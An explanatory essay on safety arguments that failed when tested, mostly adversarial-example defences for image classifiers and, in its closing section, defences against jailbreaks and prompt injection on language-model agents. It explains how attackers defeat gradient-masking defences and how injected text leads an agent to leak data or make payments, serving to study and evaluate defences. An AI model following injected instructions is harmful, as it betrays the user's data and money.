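# Safety-by-construction arguments that failed when tested empirically

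## What is a safety-by-construction argument, and how can it be tested?

A safety-by-construction argument, or structural argument for short, is an argument that a system has a safety property because of its design or because of a theorem about it. For example, if the wire holding up an old railway signal's arm breaks, gravity pulls the arm down to "stop", and people can believe this without repeatedly testing it. In artificial intelligence, designers have argued that an image classifier resists tampering because a theorem limits how much its answer can change, or that people can understand a model because it computes its decisions from named concepts.

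The alternative is a behavioural claim, which rests on how a system behaved in tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a taxonomy of safety arguments, similarly distinguishes between deductive arguments based on a system's architecture and safeguards, and evidence from tests, user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes fail to crash. They complain that developers usually justify releasing an advanced AI model with a much weaker argument, that they looked for problems and found none.

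There are good reasons to want more than test results. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT and that users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They grant that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on the same kind of roads. But this inference is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching the customary 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also stops being valid if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

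This method cannot test some properties at all. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives. This is why there is still interest in guarantees. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, has a section on "guaranteed safety by design", which covers verified programs and systems built from verified parts.

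### The three premises

A structural argument needs three premises to get from a design to safety:

1. The inference premise: in an idealised model of the system, the design feature guarantees the stated property.
2. The implementation premise: the system as built, trained and run behaves as the idealised model says.
3. The specification premise: the stated property is the safety property people want.

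The door interlocks on a microwave oven illustrate a safety-by-construction argument. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance page *Microwave Ovens*, every oven must have two independent interlocks that stop the microwaves the moment someone releases the latch or opens the door. Each interlock can be modeled as a switch that opens when the door does. Either open switch cuts the power, so the oven cannot run with its door open even if one switch sticks closed.

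Now suppose a designer draws the two switches side by side, so that current can flow through either, and still concludes that one stuck switch does no harm. That conclusion is wrong, because one stuck switch is enough to keep the oven running, so the inference premise is false. The other two premises are true, because the factory follows the drawing exactly and the door seals so well that an open door is the only danger.

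The implementation premise has failed in real kitchens. In a letter about ovens that ran with their doors open, the FDA traced the danger to miswired circuits. The reasoning about two switches in series was sound, but these ovens were not wired that way. The agency urged manufacturers to adopt designs that made the wiring mistake impossible or kept a miswired oven from running with its door open. This structural remedy adds a new implementation premise, that the new designs are themselves built correctly.

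Finally, an oven with sound logic and correct wiring can still have a warped door seal and leak microwaves while the door is shut. The interlocks do keep it from running with the door open, but that is narrower than the protection from microwaves that people wanted. The federal rule, as printed in the eCFR (the online edition of US regulations), requires a leakage measurement as well as the switches. Leakage 5 centimetres from the oven's surface may not exceed 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale, or 5 after sale.

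Dalrymple and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets a safety specification, relative to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, even a flawless proof guarantees only that the property holds with probability at least 90% over a hundred steps and 14% over two thousand.

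Computer security researchers learned earlier that a system proved secure can still be broken. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot argue that a proof covers a mathematical system, not a real one, and that only observation can show how closely the two match. One of their examples is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Cryptographers had proved a variant of it secure, but researchers then attacked it successfully because the proof had left out how real programs report errors. An attacker could send small pieces of encrypted text, watch how the receiving computer responded, and recover a little information each time.

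The specification premise gets less attention, perhaps because getting the specification right looks like someone else's job. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), which argues for building the governance of AI systems into their architecture, concedes that such an architecture enforces any policy, including a harmful one, with mathematical certainty.

### Which test bears on which premise

The natural way to test an inference premise is to look for a counterexample, a case that satisfies every assumption of the idealised model but lacks the safety property. For the badly drawn oven, this can be done on paper by marking one switch as stuck and tracing the current.

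Rereading the drawing would not have exposed the miswired ovens, though. Testing the implementation premise means measuring the deployed system, with its actual wiring, rounding errors and error messages. The specification premise requires human judgement, because somebody has to compare the property in the theorem with what people mean by "safe", "the same picture" or "an explanation" and find where they differ.

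In practice, a test often shows first that the argument's conclusion is false. If an oven runs with its door open when its design was supposed to prevent this, at least one premise is false, but the failure alone does not identify which. Finding the false premise takes further diagnosis, which matters because redesigning the circuit will not fix careless manufacturing.

### Classifiers and the attacks on them

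Much of the evidence on structural arguments in AI concerns image classifiers. A neural network classifier uses a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, governed by adjustable numbers called weights, to turn an input x into a probability for each possible label. The predicted label, c(x), is the one with the highest probability. The loss measures how badly the classifier did on an input, and it is low when the true label gets a high probability. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which small changes to the weights or the input raise the loss fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss.

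Such an attack produces an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it by two conditions: the distance between the original x and the altered x′ is small, and the model's label for the altered input, c(x′), differs from the true label of x. "Small" usually means that x′ lies in a perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance ε of x. One common distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, a typical ε is 0.031, about 8 steps out of 256, and the two images look the same to a person.

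It may seem odd that so little can do so much. A toy classifier helps. Suppose it multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results, and that the sum is the log-odds of the correct label. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, then moving every number by 0.031 in the harmful direction shifts the sum by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.031, or about 9.5. That takes the probability of the correct label from 99% to below 1%. Real networks are not linear, so attackers proceed in many small steps. They compute the gradient, move the image a little way along it, pull the image back into the ball if it has strayed outside, and repeat. (The procedure depends on a usable gradient, and a model can lack one and still have adversarial examples, a condition called gradient masking.)

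The result of a test depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's full architecture and weights and knows the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of those numbers but not the values drawn. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), testers assume white-box access, which may seem unrealistically generous, in order to test a system against the worst case.

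A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, such as a list of prompts that fooled earlier language models. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks for it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that the attacker should have ample computing power, since the aim is to learn whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. A test that uses attacks held out during development is still not adaptive, because nobody designed those attacks for the defence. A structural argument that covers every attack in the ball needs an adaptive test, because passing a static one is almost no evidence for it.

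The ε-ball is an imperfect specification. In slides for a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues give two definitions of adversarial examples. They describe the first, "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network", as correct but hard to formalise, and the second, which uses ε, as easy to formalise but incomplete. For example, a rotated photograph of a cat can lie far outside the ball even though anyone can see that it shows the same cat.

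### Verifiers and explanations

Some structural arguments depend on a verifier, a program that checks whether a property holds for all inputs of some kind. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. A verifier that never reports a property as true is therefore sound, but useless. A single input that violates a property the verifier reported as true is enough to prove it unsound.

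Other arguments concern explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to decide (faithfulness) from how convincing it looks to people (plausibility). Researchers often confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

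Human judgement is a suitable test of a specification premise but not of faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's computation would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model or its input, for example by deleting the words that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg apply this standard even to models that are supposedly interpretable by design, and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified.

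All of these arguments can be used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divides a safety case into explicit claims about the system, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. One of its sample claims is that a system stays safe under stated failure conditions, "assuming the subsystems are correctly implemented", which is an explicit implementation premise.

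### What a failure proves, and which failures get published

Many structural arguments end in a universal claim that the answer is correct for every x′ in the ball. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of passed tests proves it. Even a tiny picture has too many variations to test. If each of its 3,072 values can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, the ball around it contains roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Herley (2016) states in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the same asymmetry holds for computer security in general, where observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A valid proof would therefore be worth having, and a search that finds no counterexample is informative only to the extent that the searcher was capable and tried hard.

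The asymmetry can also lead people to reject claims too readily. One adversarial example doesn't refute a claim of 90% accuracy under attack, and neither do a thousand if the test set is large enough. Jacovi and Goldberg think that research on explanations habitually relies on easy refutations. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will differ on some input, and finding that input shows little about whether the explanation is good enough for a particular job. Instead, they want researchers to measure how closely an explanation matches the model.

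A case counts as evidence about structural arguments only if the record includes a definite claim derived from a system's structure, a published test of that claim, and a reported result. This excludes assurances too vague for any result to contradict, and failures of systems about which nobody had made a definite claim.

Even with that rule, the published record is biased toward failures, because unsuccessful attempts to break a defence usually don't become papers. Herley and van Oorschot report a growing view among security researchers that attack papers are too numerous and get too much emphasis. Failures are also easier to remember, especially when the original promise was bold. A collection of well-documented failures can therefore show how structural arguments go wrong, but not how often. Estimating the frequency requires a sample that wasn't chosen for its outcomes. Athalye and colleagues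 came close to this when they tested all nine papers at one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof.

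## Why did defences that hid the gradient look robust?

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient of the loss, so a classifier designed to have a useless gradient should resist them. Many defences of the late 2010s got their good results this way. Some designers hid the gradient on purpose, while others had a different theory of why their defence worked and did not notice that they had hidden it.

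A classifier with a single input shows what is wrong with the argument. Suppose it rounds a number between 0 and 1 to one decimal place, then answers "bright" if the result exceeds 0.45 and "dark" otherwise. The output is constant between the points where the rounding changes, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who starts at 0.44 can't use the gradient to tell which way to move. But 0.44 rounds to 0.4 and 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so adding 0.02 changes the answer from "dark" to "bright". The premise that a classifier has no adversarial examples if its gradient is useless to an attacker is therefore false.

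Simple attacks would work, such as trying a few nearby numbers, or attacking a copy of the classifier without the rounding and using the result on the original. The gradient describes the effect of infinitely small changes, but an attacker can make larger ones.

Weakening the argument's conclusion to "attacks that follow this gradient fail" would make it true of the rounding classifier, but the specification premise would then be false. People want a classifier whose answer no small change can flip, and the weaker conclusion shows only that one way of searching for such a change fails.

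Hidden gradients can mislead robustness scores that rely on gradients, just as they can mislead gradient-based attacks. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses a staircase function, much like the rounding above, to show that one such score, CLEVER, can overestimate how hard a network is to fool.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a way of making a network less sensitive to small changes. It alters the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the network's raw scores for the labels (logits) into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

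pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature pushes the probabilities closer together. The designer trains one network at a high temperature and uses its probabilities as new labels, so that a handwritten 7 might become "60% a 7, 40% a 1". A second network of the same shape then trains on these labels at the same temperature. Once training ends, the temperature goes back to 1.

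Papernot and colleagues reasoned that large gradients make a network easy to attack, because small changes to the input then cause large changes in the output. They derived that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature shrinks the gradients, though they presented the analysis as a first step and not a definitive argument. In their tests, the defence cut the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The following year, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

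The argument's weak point was its assumption of fixed logits. Training changes the logits, and a network can cancel the division by T by making them T times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) found that networks do this. At T = 100, the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. If the correct label's logit in an ordinary network is 8 higher than its nearest rival's, the rival's probability is about 0.0003. If that gap becomes 100 times larger, the probability falls to about 10⁻³⁴⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both the probability and the gradient to exactly zero.

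Hiding the gradient does not protect a distilled network, because dividing all the logits by 100 restores the gradient without changing their order or the predicted label. Any adversarial example for the rescaled network therefore also fools the original. With this change and two minor ones, Carlini and Wagner got the attack that distillation had defeated to produce a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. They admit the comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

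A longer paper from the same year, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded on 100% of the images for distilled networks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, distillation did raise the average straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) to an adversarial example with a random target label, from 0.33 to 0.60. But the temperature, which was supposed to provide the protection, made no difference. Under the old attack, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Under the new one, the correlation between temperature and the size of the change needed was −0.05. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they had rescaled the logits.

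### Nine defences at one conference

The nine papers that Athalye and colleagues tested came from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two years after the refutation of distillation. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. A network can also develop misleading gradients during training without being designed to. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set. One of the six was a method of detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors said they had not intended as a defence.

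They distinguish three ways in which a design can spoil the gradient, and give a remedy for each.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence contains an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors. One of the defences compressed each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. To compute a gradient, a program runs the network forwards to get the output and then backwards to work out how each operation contributed. An attacker can get around a shattered gradient with backward pass differentiable approximation, which keeps the defence in place on the forward pass and replaces the problematic operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. A compressed image looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can treat compression as returning its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. Under the same assumption, an attacker of the rounding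 classifier correctly moves up from 0.44. The gradient is slightly wrong at every step of the attack, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. Using the approximation on both passes works much less well, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

Defences that use random numbers produce stochastic gradients. One of them randomly resizes each image and adds a random border, so a gradient computed for one draw is a poor guide to the next. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack, over a larger set of random patterns, as "computationally impossible". But the attacker only has to average the gradient over a sample of draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Ten draws per step were enough against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

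Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs its input through a long loop of computations, because the gradient through the loop is a product of many factors. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains, and if each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Two of the defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used such loops to "clean" an image by moving it towards images that a generative model would be likely to produce. An attacker can get around the loop by describing the image with a different set of variables, chosen so that cleaning would not change any image they can produce. The attacker can then leave the loop out when computing the gradient.

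Defense-GAN partly withstood attack, mostly because of flaws in its implementation. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model can produce. Perfect cleaning would return these images unchanged, so in theory the defence has 0% accuracy under attack. The real cleaning procedure is imperfect and often alters such images, which made that attack fail. A second attack, which approximated the backward pass, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy.

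The table compares the accuracy that designers reported under their own strongest attacks with the accuracy that Athalye and colleagues measured. The datasets differ in difficulty (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs), so the figures are best compared within each row.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming the image, for example by compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
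| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The last row shows one of the two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients. Its reported figure was the lowest in the table and the only one that held up. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to its designers, who had run a strong attack themselves.

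Their paper also lists four warning signs. Every gradient-masking defence they knew of showed at least one, although they do not promise that the list is complete:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps. The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can, so it must be getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
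- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a dog, so every attack ought to succeed.
- Random changes inside the perturbation ball find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

All four show up in attack success rates, so a tester can check for them without first working out how the defence hides the gradient.

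### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding started from a respectable theory. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, so that thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, as in the toy classifier with 3,072 inputs. Thermometer encoding was meant to break this linearity by replacing each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to the value usually leave the row unchanged, and the network no longer receives a single number that it can multiply by a weight.

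Thermometer encoding changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient attacks do not apply to it. The designers therefore built their own attack for encoded images. Against that attack, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. When they also trained the network on adversarial examples, accuracy rose to 80%, which would have been far better than any other defence in the group.

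One warning sign was already in the designers' own results. Adversarial images made for a different network cut the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, a larger drop than attacks with full access to the encoded network caused.

Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a smooth ramp on the backward pass. The accuracy of a network without adversarial training then fell to 1% at half the permitted distance and to 0% at the full distance, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves roughly 50%. The encoded network did worse because it had been trained only against the designers' weak attack.

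These results don't refute the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. They undermine the step from the theory to the design, because an encoding can remove the usable gradient without removing the linear behaviour that the theory blames. The designers had a plausible cause and made a change to address it, but the good score that followed came from hiding the gradient.

### Why adversarial training held up

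Adversarial training, the other defence that survived in 2018, makes no attempt to hide anything. During training, the designer attacks the current network, takes the worst image found in the perturbation ball around each training image, and adjusts the weights to classify that image correctly. Formally, training looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

max over δ in [−ε, ε]ᴺ of loss(x + δ; θ)

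where N is the number of values in the image. The maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who put the method in this form, approximated it with the usual many-step gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

This procedure needs a usable gradient to find adversarial examples to train on. It also tests the network against a strong attack thousands of times before anyone publishes a result. Madry and colleagues had run checks for all four warning signs. Athalye and colleagues attacked the network successfully on some images but could not push accuracy below what its designers had claimed. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031.

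The claim that survived, for adversarial training, was empirical. Nothing in the design guarantees any particular accuracy, and the results show only how the network performed against the best attack available. Athalye and colleagues note that training on one kind of small change gives limited robustness to others, and that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), training against a one-step attack is also unstable and sometimes produces a network that masks its gradients, as the failed defences did.

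Robustness has improved slowly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 and listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. At an ε of 8/255, practically the same as in 2018, their mean accuracy under attack is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about one image in four under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An adaptive attacker could do better, so these accuracies are upper limits.

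The leading model also uses a technique that partly hides the gradient. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the technique, acknowledges that it masks the gradient whenever a value inside the network is close to its average. To check whether the improvement was more than masking, the paper tested a smaller network with an attack that uses no gradients. Accuracy under that attack rose from 57.37% without the technique to as much as 61.52% with it, a gain similar to the one under gradient attacks. This makes masking alone an unlikely explanation for the gain.

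Larger networks and more training data may not close the whole gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too. For those images the ε-ball is the wrong specification, because it includes pictures that no longer clearly match their labels.

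### Bayesian neural networks

The designs so far rested on informal reasoning, but Bayesian neural networks came with a theorem. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior, instead of the single set of weights in an ordinary network. The posterior gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. To classify an image, the program draws many sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions.

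Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this averaging cancels the gradient. Suppose every training image has two pixels and the second is always black. The data then don't determine how the output should respond to the second pixel. As that pixel brightens, the output of one network that fits the data perfectly might rise, while the output of another might fall by the same amount. Each network is easy to attack through the second pixel, but the two effects cancel when the outputs are averaged.

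Real images resemble this case in that they occupy only a thin part, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. The argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every set of weights in the average has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The gradient along the manifold is therefore zero, and any remaining gradient points away from it.
2. For every network with a gradient v pointing away from the manifold, there is another that gives identical answers on the manifold and has the gradient −v.
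3. Networks that fit the data equally well have equal probability, so these gradients cancel in the average.

Carbone and colleagues conclude that the expected gradient is zero at almost every point of the manifold, which they describe as provable immunity to gradient-based attacks. The theorem requires infinite data, a very large and fully trained network, a prior (the distribution over weights before training) that favours no particular weights, and draws from the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic network. They acknowledge that the limit is "never realised in practice" and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it.

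The third step was incomplete. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, an extended version of the work, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier paper had only conjectured the cancellation. For the gradients to cancel, the networks with gradient v and those with gradient −v must carry the same total probability, and showing that an opposite network exists doesn't establish this. They prove the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, assuming that the data manifold is a linear subspace. Under that assumption, any blend of two valid images is also a valid image, which is not true of handwritten digits, though they expect the result to hold approximately in other cases. Even where the cancellation holds, only the average gradient vanishes, and the individual networks can all have large gradients.

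The experiments seemed to confirm the theory. Carbone and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate practical way of sampling from the posterior. They reported 97.0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, but only 85.0% when they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. Random noise did more damage than a targeted attack in three of their four experiments. They took this as evidence that the gradient had vanished and the attacks were therefore ineffective. This result is also very close to the last warning sign in the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues, which Carbone and colleagues cite.

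Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found three faults in the attack:

- It averaged the gradients of the separate networks, when it should have followed the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction, which is what the classifier uses.
- Large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradient to zero for many images, much as in defensive distillation.
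- The code applied the softmax twice.

With these corrected, accuracy under PGD fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.19%. For networks trained with variational inference, which approximates the posterior with less computation, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods on three datasets. At the usual ε for MNIST, 0.3, the networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 0.57% accuracy under PGD, and an ordinary network of the same design kept 1.10%. That ε is three times the value in the 2020 experiments, which favours the attacker, but at smaller values they again found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. Bortolussi and colleagues still report that Bayesian networks resist attacks that use no gradients, but this does not make the networks robust if gradient attacks succeed.

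Feng and colleagues found that a real network, with finite data and an approximate posterior, did have a gradient that an attacker could follow. This counts against the implementation premise, though they do not dispute the mathematics of the limit. The inference premise would be doubtful even in the limit, because a zero gradient at an image does not determine the average prediction a distance ε away. Carbone and colleagues had themselves pointed out another gap between the theorem and real networks. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so a nearly zero gradient can still guide an attack if its sign is right.

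## Why did defences keep failing after the fault was known?

By 2018, researchers knew that hiding the gradient does not make a classifier robust, and Athalye and colleagues had shown how to attack each kind of defence that does it. New defences still kept failing. The evidence comes mainly from four studies, published between 2017 and 2025, in which researchers re-tested other people's defences by attacking them. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of these studies, so they are not fully independent, but a separate group ran the other one and got a similar result.

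### Ten detectors

By 2017, efforts to classify adversarial examples correctly had gone so badly that some researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. They assumed that adversarial examples differ intrinsically from ordinary images, so a detector could pick them out. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers. Six did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

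One of the detectors was a network trained to put adversarial images in an extra class. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about the detector succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. The detector had learned to recognise the attacks in its training data, and nothing guaranteed that other adversarial examples would look like them.

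The most successful detector switches off random parts of the network, repeats this several times, and rejects an image if the network's answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They could have called the detector fairly robust, but they worked out why the attack was failing, changed the quantity it was optimising, and fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than before, although people still could not see them.

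### Thirteen defences with better tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences with an adaptive test had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and beat all thirteen with techniques already in the literature. Twelve of the design teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

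"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, because their notes on the individual defences record no explicit adaptive analysis for three of the thirteen. Still, as many as ten teams knew exactly how their defence worked, tried to break it, and missed the failure. The table shows six of the thirteen, all on CIFAR-10. The permitted change is about 8/255 in every row except the first, where it is 0.01.

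| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy in the re-test | What the designers' test lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48.4% | 0% | Enough steps and repeats |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | A numerically stable gradient |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | A strong attack that does not rely on the exact gradient |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaging over the defence's random choices |
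| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging the gradient at every step |
| One detector per label | 30% | 11% | An objective that matched the attacker's goal |

The first row can be explained entirely by how much harder the later attackers tried. The designers had trained several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, so that one altered image would be unlikely to fool them all. They tested this defence with attacks of ten steps per image. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the size of each step, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 5% and, after a few repeats, to zero. The designers had tried many attacks, but three of them were so alike that if one failed, the others probably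 would too.

Other teams tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier one, but didn't adapt it to the new defence. ME-Net, for example, deletes pixels at random and then reconstructs the picture. Its designers tested it using the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used on such reconstructions, but they didn't average over the random deletions.

The defence with one detector per label was the most careful of the thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. An attacker only has to fool the detector for the label that the classifier has chosen. The attack that the designers used to test their defence also raised the scores of the other detectors, which wasted part of the change it was allowed to make to the input.

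K-winners-take-all was designed to destroy the network's gradient, two years after "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" was published. Its designers assumed that an attack with full access to the gradient is always stronger than one that can only query the model. That is false for any function whose output changes in jumps, such as the rounding classifier. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over thousands of random points near each image. The defended network was far less robust than adversarial training alone would have made it, because its designers had trained it against an attack that did not work.

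Some of the defences kept part of their accuracy. Another version of the one-detector-per-label design fell only from 55% to 37%, and mixup inference fell roughly to the level of the adversarially trained network inside it. Tramèr and colleagues say they do not regard the underlying techniques as worthless. They object to the designers' evidence, which could not show whether a technique worked.

### Prompt injection

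Research then moved to language models, where attackers have different aims. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection is usually an attack on the user by someone else. An agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) reads outside text in which an attacker has hidden instructions. If the agent follows them, it may send private data to a stranger or make a payment. The model receives the user's request and the outside text in one input, so it has to work out which instructions to follow.

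Several defences try to separate the user's request from outside text more clearly, for example by putting markers around the outside text or repeating the request after it. The reasoning is plausible, but markers are only more text, and nothing in how a language model works guarantees that they will affect its output as intended.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tried eight defences on 100 test cases. Their agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and the attacker had full access to both the model and the defence. On Vicuna, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time with no defence and as little as 12% of the time with one. Once Zhan and colleagues tailored the attack to the defence, it succeeded more than half the time in every case, including on Llama, where ordinary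 injections had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence. (This does not mean that the defences made matters worse, since the tailored attacks were also much stronger.)

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a larger re-test, which has since appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported success rates near zero for the attacker. Their own success rate was above 90% against most of them. Each defence kept its own benchmark, so the rates are not comparable with one another, but the gaps are large:

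- Two defences that mark outside text or repeat the user's request had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
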